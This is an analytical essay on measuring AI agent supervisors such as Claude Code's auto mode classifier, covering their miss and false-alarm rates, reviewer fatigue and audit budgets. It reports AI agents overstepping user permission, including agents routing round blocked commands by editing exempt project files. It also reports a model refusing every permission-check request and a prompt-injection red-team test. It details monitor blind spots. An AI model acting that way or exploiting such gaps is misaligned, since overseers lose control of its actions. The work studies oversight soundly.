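Test cases become less useful for measuring a supervisor once developers have used them to improve it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement was real. The published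 fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, combines both sets, so it partly reflects cases that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't an estimate for real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

### Comparing the supervisor with people

A third source of known violations is the people who work alongside the supervised system and report what they notice. OpenAI has said that its monitor of internal AI agents flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that this result "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases".

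The study with paid testers gives an idea of how large this bias can be, because the researchers knew about all 1,053 dangerous commands. The commands that testers refused were also easier for auto mode's classifier to catch. It blocked 137 of those 143, or 96%, but only 89% of the full set. An estimate based only on the commands that testers caught would have put the miss rate at 4% instead of 11%.

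Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can also estimate how many cases two observers both missed. If the observers work independently, the estimated total is the product of their two counts divided by the number of cases both caught, here $937 \times 143 / 137 \approx 978$. The testers and auto mode together caught 943 different commands, which would leave about 35 that neither caught. The true number was 110. The estimate was too low because the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

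Human reports can still reveal real misses. If an employee reports a violation that the monitor passed, the operator can look for others like it. Perfect agreement between the monitor and the reports is much weaker evidence, because the monitor could have missed many violations that nobody noticed.

### From violation to detection

A supervisor's flag is often only the first step. AI developers commonly review their internal agents' transcripts after the event: a monitor flags suspicious ones, further filters discard some of the flags, and human reviewers decide which of the rest need a response. A violation counts as detected only if it gets through every stage:

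$$\text{detection} = \text{coverage} \times \text{flag rate} \times \text{survival through later filters} \times \text{reviewer escalation}.$$

Each factor is a share of the violations that reached that stage. Suppose agents commit 1,000 violations and the monitor examines 950 of them. It flags 90% of those, or 855. Later filters keep 80% of the flagged violations, which leaves 684, and reviewers escalate 85% of these, or 581. The whole process misses 42% of violations, although the monitor misses only 10% of the violations it examines. A perfect monitor would raise detection only from 58% to 65%, so this developer would do better to look at its filters and reviewers first.

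Outsiders currently can't do this calculation for any AI developer. GovAI found that both Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer. OpenAI publishes how well its monitors' judgments agree with those of employees, which doesn't supply any of the four factors. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

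GovAI recommends that developers report the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying the three would give the whole formula, since the second combines the flag rate with survival through later filters. GovAI also recommends reporting the delay between an attack and its detection. All of this depends on the synthetic attacks resembling real ones, which GovAI recommends separately.

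In the formula, coverage is the share of violations that the monitor examines, but a developer can readily measure only the share of all outputs that the monitor examines. These shares may differ considerably if violations are concentrated where the monitor doesn't look.

### Why auto mode has both a 17% and an 81% miss rate

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and ETH Zurich independently tested auto mode, and their data can be used to fill in the formula. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 128 prompts that left some doubt about how far the user's permission extended. The prompts covered four kinds of maintenance task: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. A prompt might ask the agent to cancel the user's old jobs for a certain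 range of tickets, on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. For each prompt, fixed rules determined exactly which items the agent was allowed to touch.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81.0% with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 87%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

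Part of the reason is coverage. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies. In the test, 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were such edits, so the classifier never saw them. The lists of jobs and stored files were themselves files in the project folder, and an agent that couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item sometimes edited the list instead. These edits included 51 violations. Since auto mode blocks actions itself, without filters or reviewers after it, only the first two factors of the formula apply:

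$$\frac{91}{142} \times \frac{27}{91} = 64\% \times 30\% = 19\%.$$

The classifier examined 91 of the 142 violations and blocked 27 of those, so it missed 81% overall. If it had examined all 142 and blocked the same share, it would still have missed 70%. The exempt edits therefore account for only about 11 percentage points of the miss rate, and the low block rate accounts for the rest.

The results for individual tasks show that the share of all actions a classifier examines is a poor guide to the share of violations it examines. In the job-cancellation tasks, the classifier examined 47 of 89 actions (53%) but 30 of the 32 violations (94%). When clearing out stored files, the agent made 49 of its 84 violations through exempt edits, so the classifier could have stopped at most 42% of them.

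Anthropic's own figure of 17% comes from 52 real cases in which an agent working for one of its employees tried to do more than the employee wanted. Anthropic took them from sessions where the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Ji and colleagues built their test almost entirely from questions of this sort, in which permitted and forbidden items closely resemble each other.

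A miss rate is an average over different kinds of violation, so it changes with the mixture. Suppose a supervisor misses 10% of clear violations and 70% of ambiguous ones. It misses 16% overall if one violation in ten is ambiguous, and 70% if all of them are. Both published figures could therefore be correct for the same classifier, and Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The table lists the miss rates that the two groups measured.

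| Violations tested | Measured by | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted dangerous commands | Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of an agent doing too much | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier examined | Ji and colleagues | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81% |

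The planted-command figure is for a later version of the classifier than the others, so differences between the test cases don't explain all the variation. None of the five figures is a reliable estimate for a typical user. The 52 real cases come closest, but they include only violations that somebody noticed, so 17% is probably too low. The test by Ji and colleagues used one model, artificial tasks and simulated tools, so its figure is probably much too high for ordinary work. It may still be more relevant than the 17% for a user whose project folder holds the settings of a live system.

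The labels affect these results less than the choice of cases does. A language model decided which of the 253 actions were violations, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. The false-alarm rate depends more on how the researchers counted repeated attempts. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried again with each service separately, and the researchers counted each further block as another false alarm.

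### How many test cases a miss rate needs

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 8% to 30%. If the true rate were about 8%, nine or more misses would occur only about one time in forty, and nine or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were about 30%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take around 220 cases. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires its agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt.

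This interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for violations missing from the sample because nobody noticed them, and collecting more cases the same way wouldn't fix that.

A test in which the supervisor misses nothing doesn't show that its miss rate is zero. If the true rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

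$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If auto mode had caught all 52 actions, its miss rate could still have been almost 6%. It takes about 300 cases without a miss to show that a miss rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The same calculation gives the 59 cases that Gao needed to certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

The number of independent cases is often smaller than the number of trials. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tried to hijack coding agents by hiding instructions in the material they read. Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. If the attempts were independent, this would mean a success rate below about 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If runs of the same scenario tend to end alike, the number of independent cases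 is closer to 72, and the limit rises to about 4%. Ji and colleagues handled a similar problem by calculating their interval from whole prompts instead of single actions.

The result is even weaker evidence of the classifier's own miss rate. With auto mode switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. The classifier had almost nothing to catch, so a much worse one might also have finished the test without a failure.

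### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

AI developers choose what to publish about their monitors, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, and the largest must also break these figures down by official EU language.

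TikTok reported for that period that "97.6% of automated enforcement decisions" had been confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. This figure is precision, and it doesn't measure misses because it is calculated only from the posts that TikTok's systems acted on. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts and 976 of them are violations. Its precision is 97.6% whether the platform had 1,040 violations, of which the system caught 94%, or 10,000, of which it caught 10%. A platform can increase its precision by raising the threshold for removal, but its system then misses more violations.

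Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is also a poor measure when violations are rare. The supervisor in the first section's table has an accuracy of 99.0%. A supervisor that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%, since only 100 of the million actions were violations.

The remaining metric, recall, does measure misses, but the regulation asks for recall "for automatically removed content", and a set that contains only removed posts has no misses. Platforms therefore had to decide which other violations to count. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports wide differences between platforms. Facebook reported a recall of 52% and TikTok 93.8%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements.

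The three figures together reveal something about the posts each platform used for its calculation. For every violation in the set, there are $1-R$ misses and $R(1-P)/P$ false alarms, where $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision. If $A$ is accuracy, the share of violations in the set must be

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,(1-P)/P}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. It assumes that each platform calculated all three from the same set of posts.

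| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
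| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

(Facebook and Instagram seem to have rounded their accuracy up to 100%, which allows only an upper limit.)

Violations made up about 96% of TikTok's set, although the platform removes only around 0.5% of uploads, so most of the set was probably content that TikTok had already identified as violating. Social Media Today gives the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that TikTok's automated systems handled without human review. For the following six months, it reported that 94.1% of TikTok's removals were automated. TikTok's "recall" may therefore be the share of known violations that software removed before a person did. If so, violations that nobody found would not count as misses.

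Recall depends on how a platform finds violations, not directly on how common they are. All the recalls below 90% come from sets in which violations were rare, as they are in ordinary traffic. Facebook's 52% may therefore reflect a more demanding measurement rather than a worse supervisor. YouTube's 0.15% is so low that it probably measures something else. If YouTube counted only removals made without a person, any violation that its software flagged and a reviewer removed would count as a miss. A system that flagged nothing would have matched YouTube's 98.9% accuracy on the same posts.

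Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of posts, because 94% precision and 95% recall imply at least 89% accuracy, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged over several systems. TikTok's figures are hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but its accuracy under the new template was 91.8% for the second half. The drop seems more likely to come from a change of definition than from a tenfold rise in errors.

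The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the common format makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take in a given area. The error figures don't yet allow this comparison, and the breakdown by language is incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, which can hide a classifier that works badly in a minority language.

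The European Commission's template also requires platforms to report users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. This measure may be more useful for judging misses. A platform can estimate it by drawing a random sample of views and having people label what was on the screen. This random audit includes violations that neither the software nor any user had reported. Because the measure counts views, one missed video with a million views weighs as much as a million missed videos with one view each.

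## Escalation from a fast check to a slow check to a person

Careful checks are often too slow or expensive to run on every action, and quick ones make too many mistakes, so operators often run checks in sequence. A fast check examines every action, a slower one reviews only what the fast check flags, and a person may decide the cases that remain. Anthropic's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic has published error rates for its two automated stages.

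### How errors combine in series

Suppose a supervisor blocks an action only if two checks both flag it. The first has recall $r_1$ and false-alarm rate $f_1$. The second upholds a share $r_2$ of the first check's true alarms and a share $f_2$ of its false ones. Together they have

$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = f_1 f_2.$$

A second check that reviews only the first check's alarms can't raise new ones, so it can only remove false alarms and add misses. The supervisor in the first section's table raised 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. A second check that upheld 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones would leave about 86 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 7.9%, and the miss rate would rise from 10% to 14.5%.

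The second check multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by $r_2/f_2$, which is 9.5 here. If the ratio were one, discarding alarms at random would work just as well. An operator has to measure $r_2$ and $f_2$ on actions that the first check flagged, because multiplying error rates from separate tests assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, and similar models often make the same ones.

The second check examines only what the first one flags, so it can't catch a violation that the first one missed. It therefore makes sense to give the first check a low threshold and use the second to filter out false alarms. An operator can instead block an action if either check flags it, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

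### The steps in auto mode

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, and the company's earlier engineering post describe what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user has set for allowing, refusing or asking about particular commands. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command.
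2. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check.
3. For everything else, a language model acts as a fast filter. It answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model receives the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the reasoning check also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives a refusal and can try another approach.
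6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user.

The count of three resets whenever the supervisor allows an action, but the count of twenty continues through the session until it triggers a handover. If the user approves the blocked action, auto mode resumes. Claude Code originally ended runs that had no user to ask when they reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action, so the reasoning check's decision is final in those runs.

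Both automated checks receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or most of what its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get a bad action approved, and the tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Giving it only the commands produced the fewest misses but made it block actions the user had plainly asked for.

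By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What the reasoning check gains and loses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on the 52 real cases from the previous section and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

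| | Fast filter alone | Both checks | Alarms the reasoning check upheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms, ordinary work | 8.5% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Misses, real cases | 6.6% | 17% | 89% |
| Misses, synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In the real cases, the reasoning check upheld 89% of the true alarms and only about 5% of the false ones, so it multiplied the odds that an alarm was true by about 19. The check did far better than discarding alarms at random, but it also let through about one in nine of the violations that the filter had caught.

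Whether this is a good exchange depends on the costs. By the cost rule for choosing between two arrangements, the reasoning check is worth adding only if

$$\frac{C_{miss}}{C_{FA}} < \frac{8.5\%-0.4\%}{17\%-6.6\%}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If one in 1,000 checked actions is a violation, the right-hand side is about 780. Over a million such actions, adding the reasoning check to the fast filter prevents about 81,000 false alarms but causes 104 more misses. An operator who thinks a miss is worse than 780 false alarms should use the fast filter alone.

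That number is very uncertain. Anthropic gives no base rate, and the break-even ratio would be about 77 at one violation in 100 and about 7,800 at one in 10,000. The added misses are only about five of the 52 real cases, so even at the original base rate, sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere from roughly 400 to 2,500. (A miss rate of 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) Calculating the ratio from the synthetic attempts instead gives about 2,100. The figures also describe an earlier version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

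An independent test accidentally showed what happens when the second check stops working. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing auto mode's classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to answer any of the 197 requests for a reasoned decision. Claude Code treats such a refusal as a block, so the fast filter in effect decided alone. Misses fell from 10 of 24 violations to 1, which would have looked like an improvement on its own, but false alarms on a separate set of 224 acceptable actions rose from 23 to 134.

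### Why a cheap retry makes false alarms tolerable

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% matters in a long task, which may need hundreds of checked actions. If false alarms were independent, an agent that took 200 acceptable actions would have a 55% chance of triggering at least one. A supervisor that ended the session at the first alarm would ruin more than half of such tasks.

In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Anthropic says the agent reconsiders and generally finds another way to proceed, which makes false alarms "survivable". The handover limits also allow for some false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 acceptable actions on average to reach twenty false alarms. With the fast filter alone, it would take only about 235, and the user would soon be answering prompts again.

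Retrying isn't always this easy. If the blocked action is the only way to do what the user asked, every alternative will fail too, so three refusals in a row are much more likely than they would be if the errors were independent. The agent also gets less guidance than it once did. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a refusal in most sessions now includes only a fixed phrase, because the classifier scores the severity of the action and doesn't write a reason. Retries can also confuse the user. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee had refused several requests and seen the agent continue by another route. They couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

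Quick retries also weaken the case for the reasoning check. Suppose a retry wastes 30 seconds. Then 780 of them waste six and a half hours, and the reasoning check is worth adding only if the average miss takes less time than that to repair. Restoring a deleted database could easily take longer. If each false alarm instead took ten minutes of a person's time, the threshold would be 130 hours. This doesn't quite mean that Anthropic should remove the reasoning check, because without it the false-alarm rate would be 8.5%, and agents would often reach the handover limits and interrupt someone.

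The number of refusals doesn't show how well the supervisor is working. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is working. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a refusal even if none of the actions were violations. Gusto would have to review a sample of the refusals to find out whether they were correct.

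### The person at the end

A simpler design would send everything the fast filter flags directly to a person. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype like this before auto mode existed. A small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person through a messaging app. At auto mode's rates, 1,000 acceptable actions would produce 85 requests to a person without the reasoning check and four with it.

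The difference matters because people get worse at refusing dangerous commands as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat.

The study also shows that the result depends heavily on how the checks are combined. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Both objected to another 137. If testers had made the final decision on the commands the classifier flagged, only those 137 would have been stopped, or 13%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. A person who can release blocked actions can therefore undo most of what the classifier achieves. If either the classifier or the testers could have blocked a command, just under 90% would have been stopped,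 so giving testers only an additional veto would have added half a percentage point.

Users would probably do better at a real handover than these numbers suggest. The testers had little stake in the code and saw the dangerous command as one more routine prompt, whereas a handover is rare and follows a series of refusals. Users seem to look harder at less routine requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual commands, though many of the rejected plans may have been unsuitable rather than dangerous.

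The decline within sessions is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If they didn't, people who clicked through prompts fastest may have made up a larger share of those who had already seen fifty prompts. Anthropic also doesn't give the testers' false-alarm rate, so its comparison of the two covers only one type of error.

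People did much better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed each action. A third group first set standing rules for broad types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing to allow them, forbid them or be asked each time.

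Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, the model about 54% and the third group about 40%. People may have done better here than in Anthropic's study because they saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. But fatigue doesn't explain the third group's result, because its members answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18 and still approved more of the overreach. The groups differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear, but fewer prompts evidently don't guarantee more careful answers.

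The content of the prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Even an alert person can't correct the classifier's mistakes with so little information.

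### When more escalation makes a system less safe

If reviewers tire, escalating more actions can reduce the number of violations they catch. Escalating more helps only if the number of violations sent to reviewers rises by a larger factor than their average catch rate falls. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's study, the longer list would have to contain more than 3.4 times as many violations for reviewers to catch more of them.

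Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this effect. A language model scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, and a simulated reviewer examined those above a threshold. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a capacity of $C$ reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\bigr),$$

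where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. Turan then looked for the share of actions to escalate that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if all are escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything was worse than escalating the best share of actions. When fewer actions were escalated than that, the automated check let too many dangerous ones through, and when more were escalated, the tired reviewer did.

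Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The study used no human reviewers. In a separate test of how far people agree about risk, language models played the annotators: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The curve also looks wrong in at least one respect, since Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while the fresh testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17%.

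Operators can't rely on the table's best shares for real systems either. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous or in need of approval, so even a tired reviewer usually had something worth finding. If only one action in 1,000 were a violation, escalating 64% of actions would use up the reviewer's attention on harmless ones. The model is still a useful warning that an operator can't treat the reviewer's recall as fixed when choosing how much to escalate.

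### Warnings that a person can override

Trading firms distinguish between soft blocks, which a trader can override, and hard blocks, which a trader can't. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

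The automated checks flagged the error at once. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. These stopped orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

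Further automatic controls stopped or suspended most of the remaining orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after the first pop-up, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. Several share indices dropped for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

The people who were supposed to catch such errors afterwards did no better. One desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade, got no reply and followed up four hours later. The problem was that the later stages discarded the alarms, not that the first automated check had poor recall, since it had flagged the basket in hundreds of ways.

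Both regulators criticised the design of the pop-up. The FCA argued that well-designed warnings give traders a chance to pause and reflect. That is probably true, but the second pop-up showed a single total more than 3,000 times the intended one, and it didn't help. The regulators put more weight on the London desk's lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had one, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole order.

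A hard block suited this case because the error was so far from any normal trade. A $4 billion limit is 69 times the value the trader intended, so it would rarely stop a legitimate basket, and the mistaken one exceeded it 111 times over. The same limit would do nothing about a trader who entered $580 million instead of $58 million. London's soft limit of $100 million would catch that, at the price of more false alarms, which is why traders need to be able to override it. (It was triggered on the day too, but a data feed had failed, so its warning gave no value for the basket.)

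Hard blocks also need a sensible threshold. In London, Citigroup had a hard block on each order within a basket, but its $2 billion threshold let most of the orders through. Citigroup later cut the threshold to $250 million and added the $4 billion limit for whole baskets.

The cost rule shows when an override is worth allowing. Let $p$ be the precision of the blocks, $a$ the share of false alarms that the person releases and $b$ the share of true alarms that they release. Allowing overrides reduces the total cost only if

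$$\frac{C_{miss}}{C_{FA}} < \frac{(1-p)\,a}{p\,b}.$$

At one violation in 1,000 actions, about 17% of auto mode's blocks would be correct. If users released 97% of the false alarms and, like Anthropic's testers, 86% of the true ones, overrides would be worth allowing only if a miss were less than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. If users released only 10% of the true alarms, the limit would be about 47 times. But a false alarm does more harm here than in the earlier calculation, because without an override the user can't get the action done at all.

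Anthropic's auto mode uses both kinds of block. A user can clear most blocks by specifically describing the action they want, but for actions in the "hard deny" category, which includes sending private data outside the organisation, they must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The European trading rule is a compromise between the two, since it requires risk managers to verify a blocked order before it is released. This adds a reviewer who didn't make the original mistake and hasn't just clicked through a list of warnings.

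### When another check reduces both errors

Adding a stage that can only cancel alarms always reduces false alarms but increases misses. To reduce both errors, a later check must distinguish real problems from harmless behavior more accurately, rather than just be more cautious or lenient. That often requires information the earlier checks lacked.

Yang and colleagues tested this with the automatic permission checkers of three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They used the same ambiguous maintenance tasks as the independent stress test in the previous section. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. For 132 of these, neither the user's request nor the agent's tool outputs contained the rule that the action broke. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that other people's files were off limits.

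A more capable model didn't make up for the missing rule. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to a stronger model from the same company, Codex missed 82 of 84 violations, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. They also had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure. Adding tool outputs and details such as who owned each file reduced false alarms from 25% to 16% but left the average miss rate at about 60%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a model catch a violation if nobody has told it that colleagues' files are protected.

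The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the permission covered.

| | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three checkers, although the change in Codex's false alarms could be due to chance. With the rule in place, the extra details also became useful, reducing misses in the common procedure from 9% to 1%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers derived the added sentences from the answer key. The samples were also small, with 24 violations for Claude Code.

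Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an action outside it. For ambiguous requests, then, the best time to involve a person may be before the work starts, when one question about scope can prevent many doubtful actions.

However, users may not answer such a question usefully. In Yan's experiment, people who could set rules in advance chose "ask me each time" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, 133 did so because the person approved them when asked.

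## Audit budgets and how many alarms get reviewed

Many operators can't pay people to check every alarm, so they set the alarm threshold according to how many their staff can review. If 30 investigators can each clear 20 alerts a month, the operator aims for 600 alerts a month. Tests of AI monitors often assume a similar constraint. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) sets a fixed limit on false alarms and counts how many harmful runs a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless ones.

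An operator can fix either the alarm threshold or the number of alarms. With a fixed threshold, a wave of fraud produces more alarms and the queue grows. With a fixed number of alarms, the threshold rises instead, and nobody reviews the extra cases. If reviewers take the 600 highest-scoring cases in a month with 1,000 violations, they will miss at least 400, even if the supervisor ranks every case perfectly.

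For a given number of reviews, an operator can expect to find the most violations by reviewing the cases most likely to be violations. Suppose a reviewer checks a case with a 10% chance of being a violation and leaves one with a 30% chance unread. Swapping the two keeps the number of reviews the same and raises the expected number of violations found by 0.2. The operator can keep making such swaps until no unread case is more likely to be a violation than any case on the review list. Scores that aren't real probabilities also work, as long as they rank the cases correctly.

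When potential losses differ, reviewers should rank cases by the expected loss averted per hour of review. A 2% chance of averting a $1 million loss is worth $20,000, and a 60% chance of averting a $5,000 loss is worth $3,000. But if the first case takes ten hours to check and the second takes one, the reviewer should start with the second, because it is worth $3,000 per hour and the first is worth $2,000.

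### When one more review is worth its cost

Ranking tells reviewers where to start but not where to stop. If $p$ is the probability that the next case on the list is a violation, $L$ the loss that reviewing a violation would avert and $c$ the cost of a review, the operator should continue until

$$p \cdot L = c.$$

This is the act-or-escalate rule from the section on thresholds, applied to a queue. The stopping point is $p = c/L$, which sets the size of the budget. $L$ is usually smaller than the harm a violation does, because reviewers overlook some violations and can't undo all the damage. If a violation costs $10,000, recognising it recovers half of that, and reviewers recognise 80% of violations, then $L$ is $4,000. At $20 per review, reviewers should stop when the next case's chance of being a violation falls to 0.5%.

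An operator that stops reviewing alarms earlier is implicitly treating violations as less serious. As with the threshold, the budget should depend on the value of reviewing the next alarm, not the average one, so a budget can be too large even if many of the alarms turn out to be real.

Budgets also limit how much automated reviewers can check. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared a language model that checked every action of an AI agent with one that read only the actions a cheaper check had picked out. Checking every action caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Selective checking caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%, using 69% fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

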